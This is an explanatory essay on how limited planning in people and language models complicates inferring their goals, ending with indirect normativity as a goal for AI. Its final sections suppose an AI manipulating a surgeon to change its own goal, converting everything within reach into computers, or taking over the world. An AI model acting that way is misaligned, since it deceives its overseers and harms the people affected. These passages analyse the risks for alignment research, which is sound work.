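An observer could easily conclude that the volunteers simply hated losing money. In the 100-pence group, someone who considered the whole path would also avoid it if losing 100 pence felt worse than losing 140.

To separate the two explanations, Huys and colleagues gave each payoff its own weight in their model. The volunteers weighted the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, which would make the two paths in the example about equally attractive in the 100-pence group. But explaining their choices still required pruning. In Faulkner and colleagues' later experiment, the best model included both pruning and separate weights, so a dislike of losses probably contributes too.

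A more direct test is to change the layout while keeping the payoffs fixed. When the large loss was small enough, volunteers were willing to take the profitable path in the three-move problem. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid that path. The first two moves add the same amount to either path, so someone who only disliked losses would have had just as much reason to take the profitable one. The longer problem did require more planning, because five moves allow 32 sequences instead of eight.

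Choices between two bad paths could distinguish pruning from a dislike of losses even better. Suppose one path loses 100 and then 1,000 more, while the other loses only 120. A person who always stops planning at a large loss would take the first path, because they would never notice the loss of 1,000, while a person who hates losses would take the second. Pruning can therefore make people reckless as well as timid, and a preference for avoiding losses can't explain the reckless choices.

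Time pressure is another useful tool because it limits how far people can look ahead without giving them an obvious reason to value money differently. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, cite evidence that people's planning depth depends on time pressure. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) reports that even elite chess experts play substantially worse when short of time, so expertise does not remove the need to calculate. But the effects of time pressure are harder to interpret than those of a change of layout, because hurried people may also become careless.

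Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, changed the odds instead. They had 107 adults steer a spaceship between planets that added or used up fuel. One of the two actions was a jump, which reached its target 90% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, and otherwise landed on a planet next to it. If the target is worth 20 and its neighbours −20, the jump is worth 16 on average in the first condition and 0 in the second. Someone who ignores the less likely landings values it at 20 in both conditions, while someone who dislikes uncertain gains values it at less than 16 even in the first.

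Sass and colleagues found evidence that participants both ignored unlikely branches and undervalued uncertain rewards. In this example, the two errors have opposite effects on how often people jump, so an observer who looked only at that could miss both. Participants aged 65 to 75 looked fewer steps ahead and undervalued uncertain rewards more than those aged 18 to 35.

### How well people choose where to look

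Abandoning a path after a large loss is often sensible. Sezener and colleagues calculate the value of looking one step further along a path based on how likely this is to change the decision and how much the change would gain. Suppose looking further would typically move the estimate for a path by 60 points in either direction. It would then be worth about 15 points on average if the path is 20 points behind the best one, but only about half a point if a large loss has put the path 120 points behind. A planner whose time was valuable would usually give up on the path in the second case.

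Whether people direct their look-ahead this well is hard to measure, since nobody can observe which paths another person imagines. In 2022, psychologists at Princeton and three other institutions made the process visible with a game in which 95 participants guided a cartoon spider along a web for three moves, winning or losing 5 or 10 points at each stop. The payoffs were hidden, but participants could click to reveal them one at a time, with a three-second wait after each click. The researchers then calculated the resource-rational strategy, applying a fixed penalty λ for each click. The calculation treats clicking as a separate game, in which each position is one of over four billion patterns of revealed and hidden payoffs.

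People came close to this standard. They earned 0.9 points per round less than the best strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than random clicking. This comparison doesn't depend on λ, so the researchers couldn't have tuned λ to make people look optimal. People's value loss was also modest, since their bonuses imply an average of about 15 points per round, compared with about 17.6 for someone who could see every payoff.

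They also searched sensibly. They clicked along the most promising route 82% of the time, compared with 52% for random clicking. A second experiment had three versions, with the largest payoffs at the start of each route, at the end, or anywhere. Participants changed the order of their search to suit each version. When the largest payoffs were at the end, they followed a route to its end even if it began with a small loss.

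People departed from the best strategy in two main ways. The best strategy stops searching mainly when one route is well ahead of the next best, but people gave this lead only about a third as much weight. People also preferred to explore routes from start to finish. When a third experiment let them click anywhere and the payoffs were equally varied throughout, 92% of their clicks went in this order, compared with 76% for the best strategy. This preference did little harm, because a planner who always searches forwards can do almost as well as the best strategy.

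These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that pruning is a reflex, because the tasks differed. The early losses that people looked past were only a single point, whereas Huys and colleagues used the largest loss in their game. The web and every payoff that participants had revealed also stayed on the screen, while the volunteers in the earlier task had to plan from memory. People may look ahead well when they can see their progress and still fall back on pruning when they can't.

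### Planning with most of the world left out

Planners can also simplify their picture of the world before they search it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a picture a *construal*. They propose that people choose the construal c with the highest value of representation:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

π_c is the best plan according to the simplified model, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real world, and C(c) is the number of things in the model. In the experiments, people planned routes through mazes and lost one point for each step.

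Suppose the route that looks shortest runs into obstacle A, the next shortest takes 12 steps, and obstacle B is in a corner that neither route crosses. The table uses the model's discount of 1% per step, so a plan that gets stuck forever loses 100 points in total.

| Obstacles in the picture | What the plan does | U(π_c) | C(c) | VOR(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gets stuck at A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
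| A | Takes the 12-step route | −11.4 | 1 | −12.4 |
| A and B | Takes the 12-step route | −11.4 | 2 | −13.4 |

The best picture contains only A. To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people complete 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their picture of the maze. In further experiments, the theory also predicted which obstacles people could recall, and which they uncovered with the mouse when all were hidden. Some of these mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it.

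People might remember an obstacle just because they had looked at it or passed it. So Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to new participants for the same length of time but gave them an unrelated task. Another group followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The theory still helped predict the planners' memories after accounting for both groups.

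If people really chose the best construal, they would never lose more value by leaving things out than they saved in mental effort, because the best construal must score at least as well as the complete one. If each object takes one point of effort, a planner who omits five objects loses at most five points of value, however high the stakes. As the effort per object falls to zero, so does the loss.

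But this guarantee requires knowing how a simplified plan would turn out in the real world. Ho and colleagues computed this by trying every possible picture, but they don't suggest that people do the same. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the exact best picture would take more computation than planning with everything included.

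Their alternative starts with an almost empty picture. The planner imagines moving along a route, checks the scene just ahead, and adds an obstacle only when the route is about to hit it. In a reanalysis of the maze experiments, this model predicted which obstacles people would uncover with the mouse better than the original theory (correlations of 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74). The two predicted memory almost equally well. In simulated mazes, the new model also used fewer objects on average.

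This method works well in mazes because an obstacle affects only someone who runs into it. But it doesn't keep planners from overlooking effects that occur elsewhere. For example, someone planning a drive to the station may picture the traffic along the way but forget that the rest of the family will need the car.

Leaving an object out of a model changes the consequences the planner predicts, but not the planner's utility function. The planner then ignores any effect on that object. Someone who carries a ladder through a living room without thinking of a vase will choose a route as though the vase were worthless. For side effects like this, the effective objective is the original one with the vase removed. Obstacles are different. If someone tries to walk through a wall that their model leaves out, a false belief explains this better than an unusual objective, because someone who merely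 didn't care about the wall still wouldn't try to walk through it.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tend to ignore ice when planning their routes. In their game, reaching the destination earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip, and a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. If half of those slips lead into a parked car, crossing the ice loses about 40 points on average, while a detour might lose only a few. The drivers look as though they enjoy ice, but Banerjee and colleagues couldn't reproduce one such driver's routes by adding a bonus for ice to the rewards of a driver who plans with a complete model. They tried only a few simple bonuses, so another reward function might reproduce them.

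The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Telling drivers about the ice should change their route if they had overlooked it, but not if they liked driving on it.

### Language models that look ahead but don't use it

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, compared language models with people at four-in-a-row, a game in which two players place pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They collected 9,696 texts in which 14 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and used another model to turn each text into a tree of the moves considered in it.

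On average, the deepest line in a tree was 1.8 moves long, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 moves for people, with experts looking further ahead. The comparison is rough because that research inferred people's search from their choices rather than reading it from a written record. Language models that considered more first moves won more often. Looking deeper made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for the number of first moves considered.

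The models also made little use of the deeper moves they wrote down. For every model tested, a formula that judged each option by the position right after it predicted the choice better than one that worked backwards from the end of each line. For people playing this game, the formula that works backwards predicts choices better.

To test which parts of the reasoning affected the choice, Chen, Li and colleagues deleted some of it and had three of the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference. However, the restored paragraphs may already contain a verdict that depended on the deeper analysis, which could weaken the test.

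The effective objective of these models in this game is therefore fairly clear. It is to reach the position that looks best after their next move. Unlike people who prune, they ignore later moves even when no loss comes first. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may plan differently.

Ignoring deep analysis could be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable after a few moves. Deeper search can likewise make a game program's decisions worse. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a model the correct positions several moves ahead. If its choices stayed the same, the cause would more likely be an inability to use the information than unreliable predictions.

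## Inferring the goal of an agent that makes mistakes

Drivers who overlook ice can look as though they enjoy driving on it, and people who prune their plans can look as though they hate losing money. Researchers could tell these explanations apart because they already had a particular mistake in mind. This is harder for an observer who doesn't know what mistakes an agent makes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function, its objective in numerical form, from its behaviour. This is impossible without some assumption about the agent's mistakes, however much behaviour the observer sees, but it often works fairly well when the assumption is roughly right.

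### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent's policy as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R:

p(R) = policy

The planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy and wants to infer the reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives.

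Suppose Ana sets an alarm for six every evening, but every morning she turns it off and goes back to sleep. The table gives three explanations and, for each, what a helper would do if it tried to maximise Ana's reward.

| Ana is | Her reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect maximiser | 1 for setting the alarm and 1 for going back to sleep | Make sure she does both |
| A perfect minimiser | −1 for setting the alarm and −1 for going back to sleep | Hide the alarm, or get her out of bed if it rings |
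| Sensible but biased towards the present | 10 for exercising and −6 for getting up | Help her get up |

In the third explanation, Ana counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. In the evening, both the exercise and the effort of getting up are in the future, so the alarm scores 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and she sets it. In the morning the effort is immediate, so getting up scores 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, and she stays in bed.

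All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Watching Ana for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function by which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could. Since every reward function fits Ana's behaviour, the helper can't rule that one out.

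Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Even if the observer knows the planner, behaviour reveals the reward only up to a term that depends on the agent's state, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. For example, a bonus for entering a room does not change behaviour if the agent has to give it back, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. Watching the agent in different environments can reduce this ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that one environment is often not enough to learn a reward that works elsewhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments will work in others, even if the true reward remains partly unknown.

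### Why the simplest explanation isn't the sensible one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both. They show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't lead to the sensible explanation.

Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The first two explanations of Ana's behaviour are close to this minimum because they need only a few lines more than the policy itself: "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else", and "take the action with the highest reward". If Ana could be a biased maximiser who values exercise, she could equally be a biased minimiser whose reward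 for exercise is −10. Simplicity barely distinguishes the two, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra characters.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the minimum because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture and could be false. If the brain computes behaviour from values using a biased procedure, the shortest description of the behaviour may be that procedure and those values. Even then, the sensible pair would only tie with the others, including its own reversed version.

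Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The perfect maximiser and minimiser remain simple even if the measure also counts running time, as long as the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude them, but not a mixture that uses one trivial explanation in some situations and another in the rest. One could also design a programming language in which the sensible pair of planner and reward is a single character, but that would require already knowing which pair is sensible.

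If we require an effective objective to predict new choices, we rule out a reward for doing whatever Ana has done so far. We don't rule out the reversed pair, because it makes the same predictions as the original pair in every situation.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody could derive from behaviour alone. One such assumption is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out an agent that perfectly minimises its own reward.

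The assumptions need to be quite specific. Suppose exercise is worth only 5 to Ana and getting up takes 6, but in the evening she expects getting up to take only 4. She again sets the alarm and again turns it off. This explanation is just as sensible as the one with a bias towards the present, but if it is right, a helper should let her sleep. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument.

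Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes softmax choice, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes are otherwise random. If Ana got up one morning in ten, an observer who assumes softmax choice would infer that staying in bed was better by ln 9, or about 2.2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits some reward, but that reward need not be the agent's own. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the agent's mistakes are random.

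Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an engineer needs the true reward to learn a person's preferences, but not to build a machine that only imitates that person. They expect that no model of human behaviour will be entirely right, so they derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong.

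### How much a slightly wrong model matters

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the observer's model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their observer describes the reward by parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal, and picks the θ that makes the person's observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence of the person's true action probabilities from the modelled ones.

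When actions can vary continuously, even a very small KL error in the observer's model of a person can lead to a badly wrong estimate of that person's reward. For any observations and any limit on the error, there is a possible person within the limit for whom this happens. Hong and colleagues put the squared error at more than half the largest possible. The guarantee should be only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of the range is off by at most half the range, and squaring a half gives a quarter.

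In their example, actions range from 0 to 1. A person with a low θ prefers actions near 0, and a person with a high θ prefers actions near 1. The observer sees a single action very close to 1 and infers that θ is high. But the person has a low θ and a quirk that makes a tiny interval around that action a billion times more attractive. If the interval is a quadrillionth wide, the KL error is only about 0.00001. However, the person would choose an action in that interval only about six times in ten million. The theorem allows this because an action counts as likely if its probability density is the highest, even when the person almost never takes it. Hong and colleagues accept that this construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

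Their more hopeful theorem limits the average squared error in the inferred reward:

E[ ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × average KL error

The average on the right covers only the states the person visits. The theorem assumes that the person's behaviour would identify a unique θ if the observer had the right model. It also assumes *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c. This rules out an action that becomes less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. Strong log-concavity can fail in ordinary cases, such as the paper's example of a walker who should go up if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

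The limit can also be weak, as in a softmax choice between two options where θ is the difference in their rewards. If the person never picks either option more than 90% of the time, c is 0.09, and a KL error of 0.01 limits the squared error to about 0.22. If the person may pick either option up to 99% of the time, the limit rises to about 2, because someone who almost always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is.

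Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the model of an agent affect the inferred value of its goal. In their small grid worlds, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. The simulated agents either underestimated their chance of slipping or gave too little weight to future rewards. In both cases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred value. The theoretical limits are much looser than these results. For false beliefs about slipping, the limit on the KL error is at least 75,000 times the error in the agent's probabilities.

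They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here the observer infers where the pad is. Ten people played a version of the game, often crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation. The inferred location became more accurate as the model approached the imitation. This is encouraging, but each experiment inferred only a single number, and each change to the model brought it directly closer to the correct one, whereas someone trying to improve a model of real people can't be sure that a change brings it closer to how they behave.

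### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody knows which biases people have, a program might learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network as the planner and trained it on the behaviour of simulated agents in randomly generated grids. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

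The twelve kinds of agent included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random noise. The table shows how well another agent would do by maximising the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| What the observer assumes or learns | Average result |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes softmax choice | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
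| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learns both, starting from scratch | 3% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result, because the method that predicted actions better learned almost nothing about the agents' goals. For optimal agents, the method that started from scratch predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the method that started from an optimal planner. But maximising the reward inferred by the first method achieved only 3% of the best result, compared with 89% for the second.

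Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural-network planners outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. With an exact planner, the result for optimal agents was 98%. Their averages are more favorable to learning, though, because the exact planner did badly when agents chose noisily and averaged only 72% over all twelve kinds of agent. The method in the third row would be difficult to use in practice because 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations came with known rewards, which observers of real people seldom have.

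### Modelling failed and simplified plans

Another approach is to use a plausible model of how planning goes wrong. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a limited time, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. In one puzzle, an agent wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that plans too briefly may use its key on the first door to the blue gem and find that it can't open the second. The program infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, even though the agent can no longer get it.

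The program's inferences closely matched those of eight people who watched ten such attempts, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumes softmax choice. The program also tolerated some errors in its model of the agents. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, it identified the right gem 73% of the time when the agents planned as it assumed, 79% when they were real people, and 53% when they gave up searching much sooner than it assumed. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

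Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added slips of action and confused goals, such as spelling "paer" when trying to spell "pear". In a test with 18 people, the model's inferences about what agents in the gem puzzle wanted had a correlation of 0.87 with human judgements. Leaving planning mistakes out of the model slightly improved the match for agents that had only taken a wrong step, but made it much worse for agents whose plans had failed.

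These methods can recognise failures partly because they consider so few goals. The program assumes that the agent is trying to get one of three gems and infers which one. It can't conclude that the agent wants to be locked out, although that goal would explain a failed attempt perfectly.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to people who plan with a simplified picture of the world. In its example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building, and she hasn't noticed that it is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and a standard method infers that she prefers it. The paper's program infers her preference and her picture of the city together, and it got the preference right even when she reached her favourite in only one of three grids. Of 100 people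 given the same problem, 70% were right, compared with at least 98% in three easier versions. The program's answers correlated more strongly with people's than the standard method's did (0.97 compared with 0.76), but these figures come from only four scenarios.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on the harm from ignoring a person's simplified picture, but the bound depends on the largest error anywhere in that picture. Overlooking a single door counts as the largest possible error, because the person is certain of the wrong outcome there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is then 180 times the largest reward. Nobody could lose more than 20 times that reward, so one missing detail can make the bound useless.

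### What watching and intervening can settle

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biases are undetectable even if the observer knows how a person learns and chooses. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two restaurants by Thompson sampling, the method from the bandit problems. The restaurants serve good meals 80% and 40% of the time, but the person notices only half of the good ones. Their choices will have exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person with the same initial beliefs whose restaurants serve good meals 40% and 20% of the time. In simulations with biases of this kind, trained classifiers correctly told biased from unbiased users 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing.

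This bias is fairly harmless, because the better restaurant still looks better. But the theorem also covers a person who mistakes every good meal for a bad one and every bad meal for a good one. Such a person comes to favour the worse restaurant, and an observer who sees only their choices would conclude that it was better.

Interventions can reveal some biases. The more highly people with confirmation bias rate an option, the more they discount a disappointment from it. If an observer makes every attempt at that option fail, unbiased people give up and biased people keep trying. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two groups reliably. The test can't identify someone who merely fails to notice half of the good outcomes, because a forced failure looks the same to them as to anyone else. Biechy and colleagues warn that even 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive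 in real use, and they say fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. It is unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

The agent's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that an observer can only partly infer an agent's beliefs about the world from its behaviour, which limits how well the observer can predict its choices in new situations.

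### Looking inside the agent

A natural reply is that an observer should examine how an agent reaches its decisions, since two agents can behave identically but work differently. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this using a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

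If Alice were a program, an observer could use the code to determine her goal. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the observer would need to know what the program's variables represent. Labelling a variable "chance of winning" doesn't prove that it represents that chance, and a brain has no labels.

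The reply is strong when a system has separate parts for evaluating outcomes and for searching. An engineer can change the evaluation in a chess program, leave the search alone, and see which choices change. KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning likewise showed that it misjudged large rings of stones. The observer still has to assume that the agent's goal is to increase the quantity its search increases, though hardly anyone would dispute this. The assumption is needed because the same code could describe a penalty that the search reduces. Where evaluation and search are mixed together, as they may be in a brain or a large neural network, there may be no single correct way to separate them.

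Even knowing the mechanism can also fail to settle whether a behavior is a mistake or a preference. A complete map of Ana's brain might show whether she underestimates the effort of getting up or gives less weight to the future. Underestimating the effort is a false belief, which most people would call a mistake. But if she gives less weight to the future, the map would not show whether that is an error in her planning or part of what she values. A helper will wake her if they treat it as an error, but may not if they treat it as a preference.

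### Is there a goal to find?

So many objectives fit Ana's behaviour that attributing one to her is uninformative on its own. Once an observer assumes a particular planner, far fewer objectives fit, and new behaviour can show that the combination of planner and objective is wrong. So whether a limited agent has a particular effective objective is a question of fact only given an assumption about how it plans. Evidence about the agent's internal workings can support that assumption, but deciding which departures from the ideal are mistakes also requires a value judgement.

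Small errors about the size of a known bias tend to do little harm. If the helper thinks that Ana counts future rewards at 60% of their value instead of 50%, it will infer that getting up takes away between 60% and 100% of what exercise is worth to her, instead of 50% to 100%. It will help her get up in either case. Mistaking one kind of bias for another is more dangerous. A helper that attributes her behaviour to optimism in the evening will let her sleep, which loses her 4 units a day if she is really biased towards the present. Multiplying all of her rewards by a million would leave her behaviour unchanged but make the loss a million times larger.

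The wrong explanation here predicts Ana's behaviour perfectly, so its KL error is zero. Hong and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that behaviour identifies a unique reward. Even where the guarantee holds, it bounds the error in the inferred reward, not the value lost by acting on that reward. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments can greatly amplify a small disagreement about rewards, so bounding the value loss requires knowing where the inferred reward will be used.

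## An agent told to do what we would want after ideal reflection

We can't tell from Ana's behaviour what she really wants, but she might work it out herself with enough time and information. This suggests giving a machine the indirect goal of doing whatever people would want after reflecting under ideal conditions. Nobody can compute what people would conclude, so any real agent with this goal has to guess. The agent may be sensibly cautious or confidently wrong, depending on what its guess leaves out.

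### Defining a goal without knowing it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. It relies on the idea that people can be wrong about their own values. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* treats a person's morality as a compact specification, like a short program with a very long output, instead of a list of verdicts. A person can then misjudge what their own morality implies, for example by getting a fact wrong.

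Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a mathematical definition with three steps:

1. Take recordings of one person's brain and search through possible programs for one that explains them. The result is a mathematical model of that person.
2. Connect the model to an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. Let the modelled person reflect for as long as they like and then enter a number between 0 and 1. This number is the utility U.

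The agent's goal is to maximize U. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, an online summary and discussion of the proposal, Christiano expects the person to start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues. With unlimited computing power, the person could also simulate worlds like ours and choose U based on what the agent does in them.

Nobody ever runs the process of ideal reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is easy to write down, but there are far too many primes to count.

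Christiano considered the proposal the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously be terrible to pursue, but not an adequate solution. The result might depend on whose brain the designers chose, how old that person was, and how long the reflection lasted. A person alone with an all-powerful computer might also become mentally ill or put off the task forever. These objections suggest that the ideal itself could be wrong, but even an agent with the right ideal would have to approximate it.

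### The case for trusting the agent's best guess

Supporters argue that an agent can treat U as an unknown fact and estimate it without running the process that defines it. Similarly, a mathematician can use a simple formula to estimate n to about 30 significant figures without counting primes. Christiano expects the agent to know that U would be low if it tortured people, because we can already work that out ourselves. As the agent becomes more capable, its estimates should improve without anyone having to change its goal.

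Christiano's essay *Indirect decision theory*, on the website Arbital, extends the idea from outcomes to actions. It compares two definitions:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after ideal reflection

U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be, after ideal reflection

An agent that maximises the expected value of U needs a theory of how its actions affect the world and a prior over possible worlds. If its designers choose a bad theory, they may be unable to change it later. An agent that maximises the expected value of U′ can leave these questions to the reflection as well, and act sensibly on its uncertainty about them in the meantime.

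Christiano argues that the people reflecting need only be as wise as the agent and don't have to foresee every consequence of an action. If the agent can't anticipate a benefit, it couldn't have chosen the action for that benefit anyway. This seems right for missed benefits, but an action can also cause harm that neither the people nor the agent can foresee. More reflection would help only if it revealed the harm in a way that the agent could predict. Christiano concedes that a capable system may not work by scoring every possible action.

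*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) goes further, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI will learn what people value anyway, so its designers only have to point to those values, even with a definition that nobody can compute. The post accepts that if the definition points to something else, the AI will maximise that instead.

### A harmless guess and a harmful one

Suppose an agent chooses anaesthetics for a hospital. The standard drug is worth 0, and a new one is worth 1 because patients recover faster with it. But the new drug also paralyses patients and erases their memories of the operation, so a patient who had been in agony throughout would look the same, and give the same report afterwards, as one who had felt nothing.

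People with unlimited computing power could settle the question by simulating the patients' brains. If they found that patients suffered, they would value each use of the new drug at −1,000. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% probability that they would find suffering. Each use is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 on average.

| Agent | Choice | Average value | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
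| Can compute the result of the reflection | The new drug only if patients feel nothing | 0.99 | 0 |
| Gives suffering a probability of 1% | The standard drug | 0 | 0.99 |
| The same, but can buy a conclusive brain scan for 0.1 | Scans first | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Keeps only the likelier explanation | The new drug | −9.01 | 10.00 |

The second agent knows little about U but does no harm. Its estimate of the probability of suffering can be very rough, since any value above about 0.1% leads to the same choice. The third agent finds out more before it acts, as the optimists hope.

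The last agent is confidently wrong, and ordinary experience will not correct it because both explanations predict exactly the same observations. An agent that simplifies its world model to predict observations has no incentive to keep a distinction that matters only for utility. Its predictions can be perfect, with a KL error of zero, while its estimate of U is wrong by 1,001 for each operation in which the patient suffers.

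Even the cautious agent was safe only because it had a familiar drug to fall back on. If it were equally unsure about both drugs, caution would not help it choose between them. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asks how designers could prevent a catastrophic mistake by an AI that is still too limited to understand its goal but confident enough to act. The author replies that AI will probably be less prone to overconfidence than humans are, but is only 60% confident of this and would not risk the universe on it.

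Orthogonal, a research organisation that works on such goals, aims for one that is "eventually aligned", meaning that it leads to good actions once the system pursuing it is capable enough. The designers must then ensure that the system is that capable when they launch it. This is hard to check, because nobody can compare the system's guesses with the true value of U. For the same reason, developers can't train a system by rewarding it according to U, as they might with a score in a game.

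### An exact definition may convey very little

To illustrate the difficulty, a commenter on Christiano's summary uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from data but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the designers give the agent only a hash of the brain recordings, and the definition of U begins with an exhaustive search for the recordings that match it. U is the same number as before. We can still tell that torture would lower it because we know what the recordings are for, but the agent can't learn this from the definition unless it can reverse the hash.

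Christiano replies that an agent could use people's knowledge of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubts that an agent could ask a useful question about torture before it had a usable model of a human. Modern language models make this doubt less serious because they learn a lot about people from text. They could still fail to connect that knowledge with a formal definition written in terms of brain recordings.

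The agent might also do harm while trying to learn its goal, for example by converting everything within reach into computers to estimate U more accurately. One reply in the same discussion is that an agent clever enough to take over the world would also realise that it should do so without destroying anything valuable. That requires the agent to realise this before it becomes able to take over, and nothing in the definition guarantees that order.

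### Can the agent influence its own goal?

If an agent's goal depends on what people tell it, the agent may try to change what they say. For example, if the hospital agent had to satisfy whatever the head surgeon concluded next month, it would gain by persuading the surgeon that the new drug was harmless. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identifies when this problem arises for agents that learn their values and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

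Defining the goal as a fixed mathematical fact removes this motive. Misleading the surgeon would not change the result of the ideal reflection, and it would deprive the agent of a useful source of evidence about that result.

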